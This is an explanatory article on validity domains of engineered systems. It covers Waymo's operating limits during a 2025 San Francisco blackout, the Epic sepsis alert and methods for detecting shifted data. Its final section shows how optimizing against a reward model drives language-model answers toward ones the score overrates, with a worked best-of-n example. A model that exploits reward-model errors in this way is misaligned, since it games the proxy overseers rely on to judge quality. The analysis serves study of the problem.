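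Verification also leaves the risk in parts that are easier to test. In Fonseca and colleagues' study, the specifications, shim layers and auxiliary tools typically came to a few hundred lines, and the study's test kit for these parts detects 13 of the 16 bugs. One tool in the kit deliberately damages the verified code and reruns the proof. If the proof still passes, the specification doesn't require whatever the damaged lines did. In tests on three of IronFleet's functions, the tool detected the missing rule about duplicate messages again after an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts respectively.

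## Automated driving: operating limits set in advance

The seL4 project lists what must be true of a computer for its proofs to apply. Companies that build automated vehicles write a similar list, called the operational design domain (ODD), of the road, weather and traffic conditions in which they designed the vehicle to drive itself. The ODD is therefore a validity domain that they must write down before the vehicle enters service. In San Francisco in December 2025, the robotaxi company Waymo found that its cars could handle a listed condition at a single intersection but still block traffic when the condition occurred at hundreds of intersections at once.

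### How engineers specify the limits

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021) sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. A robotaxi is at Level 4, which means it drives without human help inside its operational design domain (ODD). A Level 5 vehicle could drive wherever a typically skilled person can, so it would have no ODD. One sample ODD in J3016 allows a vehicle to drive only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. All three conditions must hold at once, so a vehicle driving on the base at 20 mph at night is outside its ODD.

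When SAE International revised J3016 in September 2026, it stated that the document is not a safety standard. J3016 defines terms, and the manufacturer chooses the operating limits, sometimes for business reasons unrelated to what the vehicle can do.

For the format, engineers can turn to ISO 34503, published as ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023). It divides conditions into scenery (fixed features such as roads, junctions and traffic lights), environmental conditions (weather, light and data connections) and dynamic elements (other road users and the vehicle itself). Each statement includes a condition, excludes it, or allows it only if something else is true. Part of the entry for an invented robotaxi could read:

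| Group | Status | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Included | City streets with speed limits up to 35 mph |
| Scenery | Excluded | Freeways |
| Environment | Conditional | Rain up to 10 mm per hour, if the vehicle stays below 25 mph |
| Environment | Excluded | Visibility under 150 m |
| Dynamic elements | Included | Pedestrians, cyclists and motor vehicles |

The numbers matter because two engineers could disagree about what counts as heavy rain, but not about whether 12 is more than 10.

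ISO 34503 warns that no practical operational design domain (ODD) will cover everything that can happen where a company deploys its vehicles. A vehicle therefore needs a fallback for when it leaves its ODD. At Level 3, it alerts a person, who takes over. At Level 4, it must be able to reach a *minimal risk condition* by itself, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. It may pull onto the shoulder or return to a depot, but J3016 also allows it to stop in its lane.

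A vehicle can request remote assistance before ending a trip early. A person elsewhere then gives advice but does not drive. In one of J3016's examples, a vehicle stops for a large object, a remote assistant sees on camera that it is an empty bag, and the vehicle drives on.

### The power outage of December 2025

On December 20, 2025, a power failure blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco, including the traffic lights at major intersections. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, reported that Waymo's cars stopped mid-trip across the city. Videos showed several standing in the middle of the street with hazard lights flashing.

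Waymo had planned for dark traffic signals. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars handle them as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 that day. At some, a car first requests a person's confirmation that it is safe to proceed. The outage caused "a concentrated spike" in these requests. The resulting backlog delayed responses, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its service, and they had worked in smaller outages.

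Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows how the size of an outage can matter so much. Suppose ten assistants each need two minutes per request, so together they answer 300 an hour. In a small outage, the cars cross 100 dark signals an hour, and the assistants could keep up even if every crossing produced a request. In a large outage, the cars cross 1,000 an hour. If half of those crossings produce a request, 500 requests arrive each hour and the backlog grows by 200. A car that sends its request after one hour waits

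200 / 300 = 0.67 hours, or 40 minutes

Nothing about the intersection has changed between the two outages, and neither has the car's software.

The timing Waymo described fits this pattern. Jain, its director of product for driving behavior, told city supervisors that the cars had few problems early in the blackout. The Voice of San Francisco reported that remote checks piled up toward evening, when the cars had met more dark signals. Nightfall and heavier traffic may also have made each intersection harder to judge, leading the cars to request checks at a larger share of crossings. Waymo's account includes no figures that would separate these effects.

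Waymo does not say whether the outage was inside the limits. A dark signal was, since the cars had a procedure for it, and so was an occasional request for help. But an ODD describes the surroundings of one vehicle, which don't include the number of other cars waiting for the same assistants. Every car could have been inside its ODD, at an intersection it was able to cross, while the fleet as a whole needed more help than Waymo could give. The assumption that an assistant would answer promptly then failed. Each condition was within the limits, and the combination exceeded them only in the sense that many cars had the same problem.

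Waymo's cars share software, as Ariane 5's two inertial units did, and the blackout was a common trigger for their requests to the remote service. A service with enough capacity for unrelated requests can have far too little when one event triggers many at once.

The fallback made matters worse because, while a single car that stops and waits is a minor obstacle, dozens can close a street. Some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, according to an analysis from Stanford CIS. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. City dispatchers also called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and at least one caller waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo blamed the slow hotline on the same surge in requests, the San Francisco County Transportation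 Authority reported, so the event that stranded the cars also delayed the people trying to get them moved.

Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and apparently no software failure in the cars. He seems right about where the shortage arose, though the cars' software did produce the requests. It is less clear how much harm resulted. At a regulator's conference in January, Waymo acknowledged that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", but Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) noted that the company did not say how many cars had stalled.

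Waymo paused its service during the outage, directed cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. Afterwards it began informing the whole fleet of regional outages. In ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), Jain explains that cars receiving this message no longer need remote assistance at dark lights. This prevents the backlog by removing the check, so the cars' safety now depends more on how well they judge a dark intersection unaided and how soon Waymo learns of an outage. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging evidence of the cars' judgement, but Waymo does not say how many involved remote assistance.

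A message about power cuts also doesn't help with other events that affect many cars at once. Waymo vehicles were part of a traffic jam during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reported that the mayor then asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies.

### Conditions that a car can't easily check

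ISO 34503 specifies how to write an operational design domain (ODD) but does not include requirements for monitoring one. A runtime monitor needs a signal and a threshold for each condition in the ODD, and for many conditions the signal is hard to get.

For example, a car that may drive itself only when visibility is at least 150 m has to measure how far it can see, but fog degrades the cameras and laser sensors it uses to do this. If the camera shows no pedestrian 100 m ahead, the road may be empty or the fog may be hiding someone. The car can check whether its sensors detect a fixed object on its map, such as a building, or it can use a weather report. However, a weather report covers a whole district, and fog can vary from street to street.

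Road markings raise a similar problem. When the software finds no lane lines, they may be worn away or covered by snow, or the lens may be dirty. J3016 describes a Level 3 highway system whose ODD requires clearly visible lane lines. When the lines disappear briefly, the system follows its map and the vehicle ahead, but if they stay missing for longer, it alerts the driver to take over. J3016 does not count every short interruption as an exit from the ODD, and it lets the driving system determine when a change calls for the fallback. This is sensible, because a car that stopped at every faded line would be a hazard, but it also means the software under test helps determine whether the test conditions still apply.

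Other assumptions concern people. A four-way stop works only if the other drivers also stop, and no sensor can confirm that before they reach the intersection. The remote service is easier to monitor because it can count the requests in its queue and report the expected wait, information that isn't available to an individual car. Dispatchers could then hold cars back when the wait exceeds a limit.

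### Failure estimates for each situation

Even when conditions are measured perfectly, an operational design domain (ODD) only classifies them as inside or outside its limits. If the minimum visibility is 150 m, then 151 m is inside and 149 m is outside, although the cameras work about equally well at both. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose keeping a separate estimate of reliability for each situation within the ODD.

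Engineers first choose a few conditions, such as rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night. These three give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 situations. The method then needs two inputs: how likely the vehicle is to be in each situation, and a record of when the component succeeded or failed. The record can come from tests or from shadow mode, in which the software runs in a vehicle without controlling it. After r successes and s failures, the estimated success rate, under the default settings, is

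(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The method also reports an uncertainty of 2 / (r + s + 2), which starts at 1 and shrinks as evidence accumulates. When the situation is uncertain, the vehicle divides the evidence among the possible situations according to their probabilities. For example, if there is an 80% chance of fog, a missed pedestrian adds 0.8 failures to the foggy situation and 0.2 to the clear one.

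Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 operating cycles with failure rates they had set, and the estimates for all eight situations converged on the true values. They next tested a real object detector, YOLOv12, on a validation set of 10,000 images from BDD100K, a collection of American driving scenes. The table shows how well it detected people.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated success rate | Uncertainty |
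|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The detector found about two in three people overall (first row), but fewer than one in four in fog at dawn or dusk. The fog estimate is based on only 22 people. If those cases are independent, its 95% range is about 0.10 to 0.44, which is still well below the overall figure, but they may not be, since several people can appear in the same image. Herd and colleagues suggest either keeping vehicles out of such conditions or collecting more data there first. These figures don't measure how often a car would overlook pedestrians, because many of the people in the images are distant or partly hidden, and a moving car has more than one chance to detect each person.

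The estimates changed fairly little when the researchers varied their starting assumptions. Switching the initial guess from pessimistic to optimistic moved the foggy estimate from 0.217 to 0.283 and barely affected the clear one. Mislabeling the weather, as a car that can't recognize fog would, distorted the estimates more. When the researchers filed some clear-day results under fog, the foggy estimate rose. Even a few errors had a visible effect because there were so few real cases.

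The number of situations also doubles with each yes-or-no condition. Ten conditions give 1,024 situations and twenty give more than a million, most of which would have little or no data. The method never discounts old evidence, so an estimate can stay high after the component has become worse. It has no estimate for a situation that nobody thought to define.

That last limit matters for the San Francisco outage. If Waymo had kept a separate record for dark signals, the record would have consisted mostly of successes from smaller outages, and the estimated success rate for December 20 would have been very high. Engineers would also have needed to track another condition, such as the length of the remote-assistance queue, and to have data from a day when the queue was long.

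### The case for simple fixed limits

A fixed limit is cruder than an estimate but much easier to check. One of J3016's sample ODDs allows a vehicle onto freeways only where there is no construction. The car can obey that limit only if it recognizes a construction zone in time, possibly from a few cones in the dark. A ban on all freeways requires only a map and the car's position, and anyone standing beside the road can see whether the car complies. California imposed such a ban in November 2026, when it ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways because of an "imminent hazard", and the company linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

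Fixed limits also suit the way regulators work. When Waymo wanted to serve a larger area with a new vehicle, California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved the expanded ODD. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) then approved the updated passenger safety plan. An official can compare a boundary on a map with the roads it encloses, but would find it much harder to approve a thousand success rates that change every week.

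Automated airport shuttles are an extreme case of this approach. They have run for decades on fixed courses behind physical barriers, which keep out most of what an ODD for city streets would have to describe, but they can't go anywhere else. A freeway ban likewise rules out many freeway trips that would have been safe, and may divert some of them to streets with more pedestrians.

The two approaches can work together. Engineers can use estimates to choose a limit and a simple rule to enforce it. For a blackout, the rule could be a maximum number of cars in any area without power, which a dispatcher can apply without data from the cars' sensors. Waymo did something similar on November 18, 2026, when heavy rain flooded streets in the Bay Area. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) records that the company had tracked the storm and reduced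 its fleet before pausing service at around 11 a.m. By then one car was blocking a flooded intersection and another had stalled across town.

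## A hospital sepsis alert and the detection of changed data

Fixed limits such as a freeway ban are harder to set for a component that learned its task from data, because its developers may never have described the patterns it relies on. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off one such component, a sepsis alert, after COVID-19 changed the hospital's mix of patients.

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Prompt treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't recognize the condition while it is developing. Epic Systems, a medical-records company, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. On Michigan's wards, a score of 6 triggered an alert.

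### Nurses report too many alerts

Nurses noticed the change first. Singh, who headed the hospital's committee for clinical AI, recalls in Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that they reported alerts "at levels that felt untenable". The hospital paused the alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) call the alerts spurious in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter that Singh co-wrote. They attribute the alerts to a changed relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, since many patients now had a fever because of a virus.

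*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. It compared the third week before each system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The average daily number of hospital patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert therefore rose from 9% to 21%.

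Part of this rise was not due to errors, because hospitals had canceled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average. If the missing patients had all been people who never triggered alerts, the daily total would have stayed at 953 and the share would have risen to 14%. The other 410 alerts came from patients who either were sicker than before or received misleading scores. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so the count does not confirm that these alerts were spurious. They add that even accurate alerts might have been of little use, since hospitals had designed their responses for bacterial sepsis.

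### Poor accuracy before the pandemic

The alert had performed badly even with the patients it was meant for. Singh's team tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan from December 2018 to October 2019 and published the results in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it. The alert's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. It missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%) while flagging 18% of all hospitalizations. Only about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

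Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated it from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Its AUC therefore measured how well the model predicted sepsis that clinicians had already recognized, but hospitals wanted a warning before then. Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports a similar result for 77,000 adults. The model looked accurate when researchers included predictions made after patients had been tested or treated for sepsis.

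This lapse was silent because a missed case produces no alert. The pandemic revealed the model's problem because it led to more alerts. If it had led to more missed cases instead, the nurses would probably have had less reason to object.

### Version 2 of the alert

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it at four health systems that had retrained it, including Michigan. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a retrained version at Mass General Brigham. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the standard version at Tufts Medicine.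 Clinicians did not see the scores in either of the last two studies.

| Setting | Hospital visits | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four health systems | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Mass General Brigham | 198,494 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tufts Medicine | 31,951 | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

Version 2 is clearly better than version 1, which had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients at the four systems. All four had used version 1 for alerts until they switched, so Michigan must have turned its alert back on at some point before November 2024. Michigan had the lowest AUC of the four with version 2. To catch 60% of cases, it needed an alert threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37, so a threshold that works at one hospital may fail at another.

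The figures in the table count each patient once, using the highest score, but clinicians receive alerts throughout a patient's stay. When Tuttle and colleagues evaluated predictions hour by hour, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 healthcare organizations still used version 1.

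### Changes in inputs, frequency and meaning

The pandemic probably changed Michigan's data in several ways at once, but it helps to consider them separately. (Optimization can also cause a shift, as it does with reward models, and monitors of language models face shifts of their own.)

The alert's inputs can change because the mix of patients changes. Statisticians call this covariate shift if a patient with given readings is still as likely to have sepsis as before. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that starts to admit more young adults. This is harmless if the training data included many young adults and their risk is easy to predict. A shift toward patients much older than any in the training data could be harmful. Inputs can also change even if the patients stay the same. The *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*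 (Finlayson and colleagues) describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that suddenly became less accurate when new software recorded the same measurements differently.

The condition can become more or less common. At Oregon Health & Science University, one of the four systems, version 2 caught 60% of sepsis cases and wrongly flagged 12% of other patients. About 64 patients in 1,000 had sepsis, which gives 38 true alerts and 112 false ones per 1,000 patients, so about a quarter of alerts were right. If only 20 in 1,000 had sepsis, the same model would produce 12 true alerts and 118 false ones, and only 9% would be right. The AUC would stay the same, because it compares one patient who has sepsis with one who doesn't.

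In practice, the frequency of sepsis rarely changes without something else changing too. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* covers more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. Version 1 of the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients.

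The meaning of the inputs can also change, which statisticians call concept shift. The table shows an invented example with 1,000 patients before and after such a change.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with fever | 200 | 200 |
| Patients without fever | 800 | 800 |
| Sepsis among patients with fever | 60 (30%) | 20 (10%) |
| Sepsis among patients without fever | 16 (2%) | 56 (7%) |

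An alert triggered by fever would flag 200 patients in each period. Before the change, 60 of them have sepsis and the alert misses 16 other cases. Afterwards, only 20 of them have sepsis and the alert misses 56 cases. The total number of sepsis cases stays at 76. Because the inputs are identical in both periods, no test that uses only the inputs can detect the change, however many patients it covers. Detecting it requires finding out which patients actually had sepsis.

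### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test compares recent cases with a reference group from an earlier period. To find out whether patients' average heart rate has changed, a hospital could proceed as follows:

1. Take n patients from the earlier period and n recent ones, and calculate the difference between their average heart rates.
2. Divide it by the standard error, which measures how much such differences vary by chance. If σ is the standard deviation of individual heart rates, the standard error is σ√(2/n).
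3. Report a shift if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Without a shift, this happens 5% of the time.

That 5% is the significance level. The power of the test is the probability that it detects a real shift. If d is the size of the shift in standard deviations, a power of 80% requires

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Adding 0.84 to 1.96 puts the expected result far enough above the threshold that the actual result will exceed it 80% of the time. To detect a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, the hospital needs about 392 patients in each group, and for a shift of 0.05 it needs about 6,272. If the standard deviation is 15 beats per minute, these shifts are 3 and 0.75 beats per minute. A small hospital may therefore miss a change that matters, and a large one may detect a change too small to affect anybody.

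A similar test works for proportions, so we can apply it to the alert counts from 2020. In the week before the first COVID-19 case, the average hospital among the 24 had about 425 patients and 37 alerts a day. In the second week of the pandemic, it had 358 patients and 38 alerts. The test result is about 0.9, which chance could easily explain. In the third week, it had 286 patients and 43 alerts, and the result is 2.6. Comparing just two days' data could have revealed a shift about a week before Michigan paused its alerts. But we made this calculation in hindsight. Michigan's own numbers may have differed, and somebody would have had to decide in advance to track the share of patients with alerts.

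Repeating the test causes another problem. If a hospital runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

This applies whether it tests one measurement on 20 days or 20 measurements on one day. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but also reduces power, and no fixed threshold is strict enough to prevent false alarms if testing never ends.

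### Test martingales

A test martingale allows a hospital to check after every patient without accumulating false alarms. It works like a gambler who bets that the data have changed. A simple version of the method that Prinster and colleagues describe has four steps:

1. Give each new case a score for how unusual it is, such as the size of the model's error.
2. Calculate the fraction of all cases so far, including the new one, that score at least as high. This fraction is the p-value. If nothing has changed, it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
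3. Start with a stake of 1. After each case, multiply the stake by 1.5 − p, which is a bet that unusual cases have become more common. A p-value of 0.1 multiplies the stake by 1.4, and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6.
4. Raise an alarm when the stake reaches 100.

Without a shift, the p-values average 0.5 and the multipliers average 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. If 1,000 gamblers each start with 1 and stop if they reach 100, their expected total never rises above 1,000, so on average at most 10 of them can reach 100. The chance of reaching 100 without a shift is therefore at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. This is Ville's inequality, from 1939. If a shift brings the p-values down to about 0.2, each case multiplies the stake by 1.3, and the stake grows from 1 to more than 100 in 18 cases.

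The method's weakness is that the stake tends to shrink while the data stay the same. If it has fallen to 0.01 by the time of the shift, the alarm takes 36 cases to sound. New cases also join the comparison pool, so the changed data eventually begin to look normal.

Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, address both problems. They compare new cases with a fixed reference set and deduct a small amount from each bet in case this set is slightly unrepresentative. They also divide the starting stake among many gamblers who begin at different times, so the one who begins just after the shift has lost nothing during the quiet period.

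Liu and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier by switching from clean photographs to versions with defects such as blur and noise. After 8,000 clean images, it needed a median of 51 more images to raise the alarm, compared with 245 for the previous method. It detected 82% of the shifts within 100 images, while the older methods detected none that quickly. The researchers also prove that any method with this kind of lifelong limit on false alarms must become slower as the quiet period grows, though only in proportion to the logarithm of its length.

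These are strong results for a sudden change with the most severe grade of defects in the collection. The method tracked only the classifier's uncertainty about each image. It can detect a shift only if that uncertainty changes, so it would have found nothing in the fever example.

### Conformal prediction and its coverage

The same ranking can attach a range to each prediction. This is conformal prediction, which Cairoli and colleagues used for their machine monitor. Suppose a model predicts each patient's temperature for the next day, and the hospital wants a range that contains the true value 90% of the time:

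1. Take 99 past patients whose data played no part in training the model, and record how far off each prediction was.
2. Sort the 99 errors and find the 90th smallest, say 0.8 °C.
3. For a new patient, report the prediction plus or minus 0.8 °C. If the prediction is 37.5 °C, the range is 36.7 to 38.3 °C.

The guarantee requires exchangeable data, meaning the new patient was equally likely to appear at any position in the sequence of 100. The new patient's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds for any model, although a bad model produces wide ranges.

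Coverage of 90% is an average over all patients. Suppose 80% of patients are under 65, and the ranges cover 95% of this group but only 70% of the older patients. The average is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. If the share of older patients rises to half, coverage falls to 82.5%, even though coverage within each group stays the same.

Weighted conformal prediction can restore the 90% coverage. The hospital counts each older patient in the calibration set 2.5 times (50% divided by 20%) and each younger one 0.625 times, which widens the ranges until they cover 90% of the new mix. This works only if the calibration set has enough older patients and the model's errors within each group have stayed the same. If everyone's errors double because the meaning of the inputs has changed, weighting by age doesn't help. If the errors follow a bell curve, coverage would then drop from 90% to about 59%.

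### Harmless shifts and hidden ones

A test for changed data can raise an alarm even when predictions have not gotten worse. Prinster and colleagues demonstrated this with a US survey of medical spending. After 500 cases, they changed the mix of people in a way that made prediction easier. Coverage rose above its 90% target, but the standard martingale still raised an alarm.

Their own method, WATCH, runs two martingales. One monitors only the inputs. When it detects a change, the main martingale, which also uses outcomes, starts to weight past cases to match the new mix, and from then on it bets only on changes that the weighting can't explain. The combination of alarms suggests a cause:

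| Inputs only | Inputs and outcomes | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | A mild change in the mix, which weighting can correct |
| Alarm | Alarm | Inputs too different from past cases to correct for |
| No alarm | Alarm | A change in what the inputs mean |

In the medical spending example, WATCH adjusted its ranges and raised no alarm. Prinster and colleagues also tested WATCH on harmful changes of meaning in three datasets, with the false-alarm rate set at 1%. WATCH detected the changes after an average of 116, 190 and 173 cases, compared with 537, 603 and 803 for an earlier method that tracks the error rate directly.

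The first four versions of the WATCH paper omitted an assumption from a central theorem. The theorem requires that a new case not depend on the order of the values before it, though it may depend on which values they were. Without this assumption, the theorem fails for a sequence of just three observations. Prinster and colleagues corrected the theorem and report that their experiments are unaffected, because the assumption holds in the setting they tested.

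Input tests also miss some changes in hospitals. Finlayson and colleagues note in their supplement that older tests for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, were positive almost only in heart attacks, while newer, more sensitive ones can be positive for many reasons. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* reports that two hospitals upgraded to the sensitive test in February 2015 and that the study's monitoring found no data shift. It did find shifts at another hospital when the counts of two other blood tests changed. We would expect this pattern if the monitoring responds to how often a test appears in the records and not to what its result means, but the pattern doesn't prove that any prediction became worse at the hospitals with the new troponin test.

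Slow changes are also easy to overlook. According to *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 did worse on patients from 2017–2019. For every 100 patients, it missed one more of the 11 sepsis cases and raised seven more false alarms. Spread over most of a decade, the extra alarms would be hard for any nurse to notice.

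### Limits on detecting unfamiliar inputs

The tests described so far need a series of cases, but a doctor may want to know whether a model's prediction for one patient is reliable. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to flag individual inputs that are unlike the training data. This is difficult because developers have to build the detector without examples of every kind of unfamiliar input it might receive.

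Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved that in some settings no algorithm can reliably learn to detect data that differ from its training data. This is plausible because, in an extreme case, a new disease could produce exactly the same readings as a familiar one, and no algorithm could then tell from the readings which disease a patient has. They also note that some conditions of their theorems may not hold in practice.

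*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) found that several of the negative results depend on a demanding definition of learning, which requires one fixed amount of training data to be enough for every possible problem. If the amount may vary with the problem, detection is learnable in several cases where it had seemed impossible. This is of limited help to a hospital, which doesn't know in advance which problem it faces and so can't tell whether it has enough data.

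Some monitors reduce each input to a single number. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves that, whenever different inputs can produce the same number, some changes in the data leave the distribution of that number unchanged. A test based on the number detects such a change no more often than it raises false alarms. For example, one patient may have a sepsis score of 6 because of a fever and another because of low blood pressure. If patients with low blood pressure gradually replace those with a fever, the distribution of scores stays the same. Tracking temperature and blood pressure separately would reveal this change but could miss others.

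*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that common detectors have a more basic flaw. Many flag an input when the model is uncertain about it, or when the model's internal representation of it lies far from those of the training data. But a model can be uncertain about a blurred scan of a familiar disease, and confident about a clear scan of a disease that was not in its training data. The paper argues that larger models, more data and training on examples of unfamiliar inputs do not remove these errors. Such detectors can still be useful, since uncertainty is a good reason for a doctor to take a second look, but the argument implies that a lack of warnings is weak evidence that the inputs are familiar.

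### Outcomes as a check

Outcomes can reveal a change in meaning that the inputs don't show, but a hospital gets them late and can't fully trust them. In the 2026 study of four health systems, a patient counted as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to place these orders, which may make the patient a recorded case and make the alert look correct. Patients whose sepsis nobody treated don't appear as cases. Wong and colleagues found that the rate of recorded sepsis did not change after the switch to version 2, which suggests that the switch had little effect on the records. The finding doesn't rule out an effect that both versions share.

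The model's measured performance also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues applied three established definitions to the same patients and scores. The share of visits with sepsis ranged from 1.2% to 2.9%, and the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94. A hospital that changed its definition could therefore see measured performance rise or fall even if the model and the patients stayed the same.

Running a model silently, as the teams at Mass General Brigham and Tufts did, prevents alerts from influencing the records. This is easier before a hospital introduces an alert than afterwards. The four health systems in the other study could not test both versions silently because they depended on the alerts for patient care. Silent tests also tend to be short. Dutta and colleagues found no decline over five and a half months, but a change as slow as the one between 2008 and 2019 might not show in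 that time.

Finlayson and colleagues recommend that hospitals also give clinicians an easy way to report problems and tell them when someone has acted on a report. This works well for an alert that goes off too often. To find the patients an alert has missed, someone has to review the records, as Singh's team did with 38,455 hospitalizations.

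## Reward models under optimization

A reward model scores answers in place of human judges. Training another model on those scores favors the answers the reward model overrates, which pushes the reward model out of its validity domain. The patients who reached Michigan's hospital in 2020 also differed from earlier ones, but nobody had picked them because the sepsis alert would misjudge them.

### Learning a score from comparisons

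People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so developers collect comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives the example of someone who asked two language models who the president of South Africa was. One answered Jacob Zuma, and the other answered Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer.

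To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, r. They then adjust it until the preferred answers tend to get the higher numbers. The standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%. If one response leads by 1 point, its chance is 73%, and if it leads by 2, its chance is 88%. These chances depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change them.

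The guarantee is the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons. In *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), reward models with 3 billion parameters agreed with people on about 71% of held-out pairs of summaries. This accuracy applies to answers like those in the comparisons, which developers collect before they use the reward model in training.

Developers can use a reward model's scores in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update to the language model makes high-scoring answers more likely.

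### Why more selection can make answers worse

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, constructed an example small enough to calculate exactly. A model can give only five answers:

| Answer | Probability | True reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| C | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| D | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| E | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

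The score is off by at most 0.1 for 96% of the output. The large errors are in D and E, which a test on ordinary answers would rarely include. Without selection, the average true reward is 0.3085.

With best-of-n sampling, the system returns C if none of the n answers is D or E and at least one is C. The probability is 0.96ⁿ − 0.8ⁿ, which is 55% when n is 8. The same method gives the other rows:

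| n | Returns C | Returns D or E | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 4% | 0.300 | 0.309 |
| 8 | 55% | 28% | 0.776 | 0.680 |
| 32 | 27% | 73% | 0.899 | 0.491 |
| 100 | 2% | 98% | 0.950 | 0.290 |
| 4,096 | 0% | 100% | 1.000 | 0.100 |

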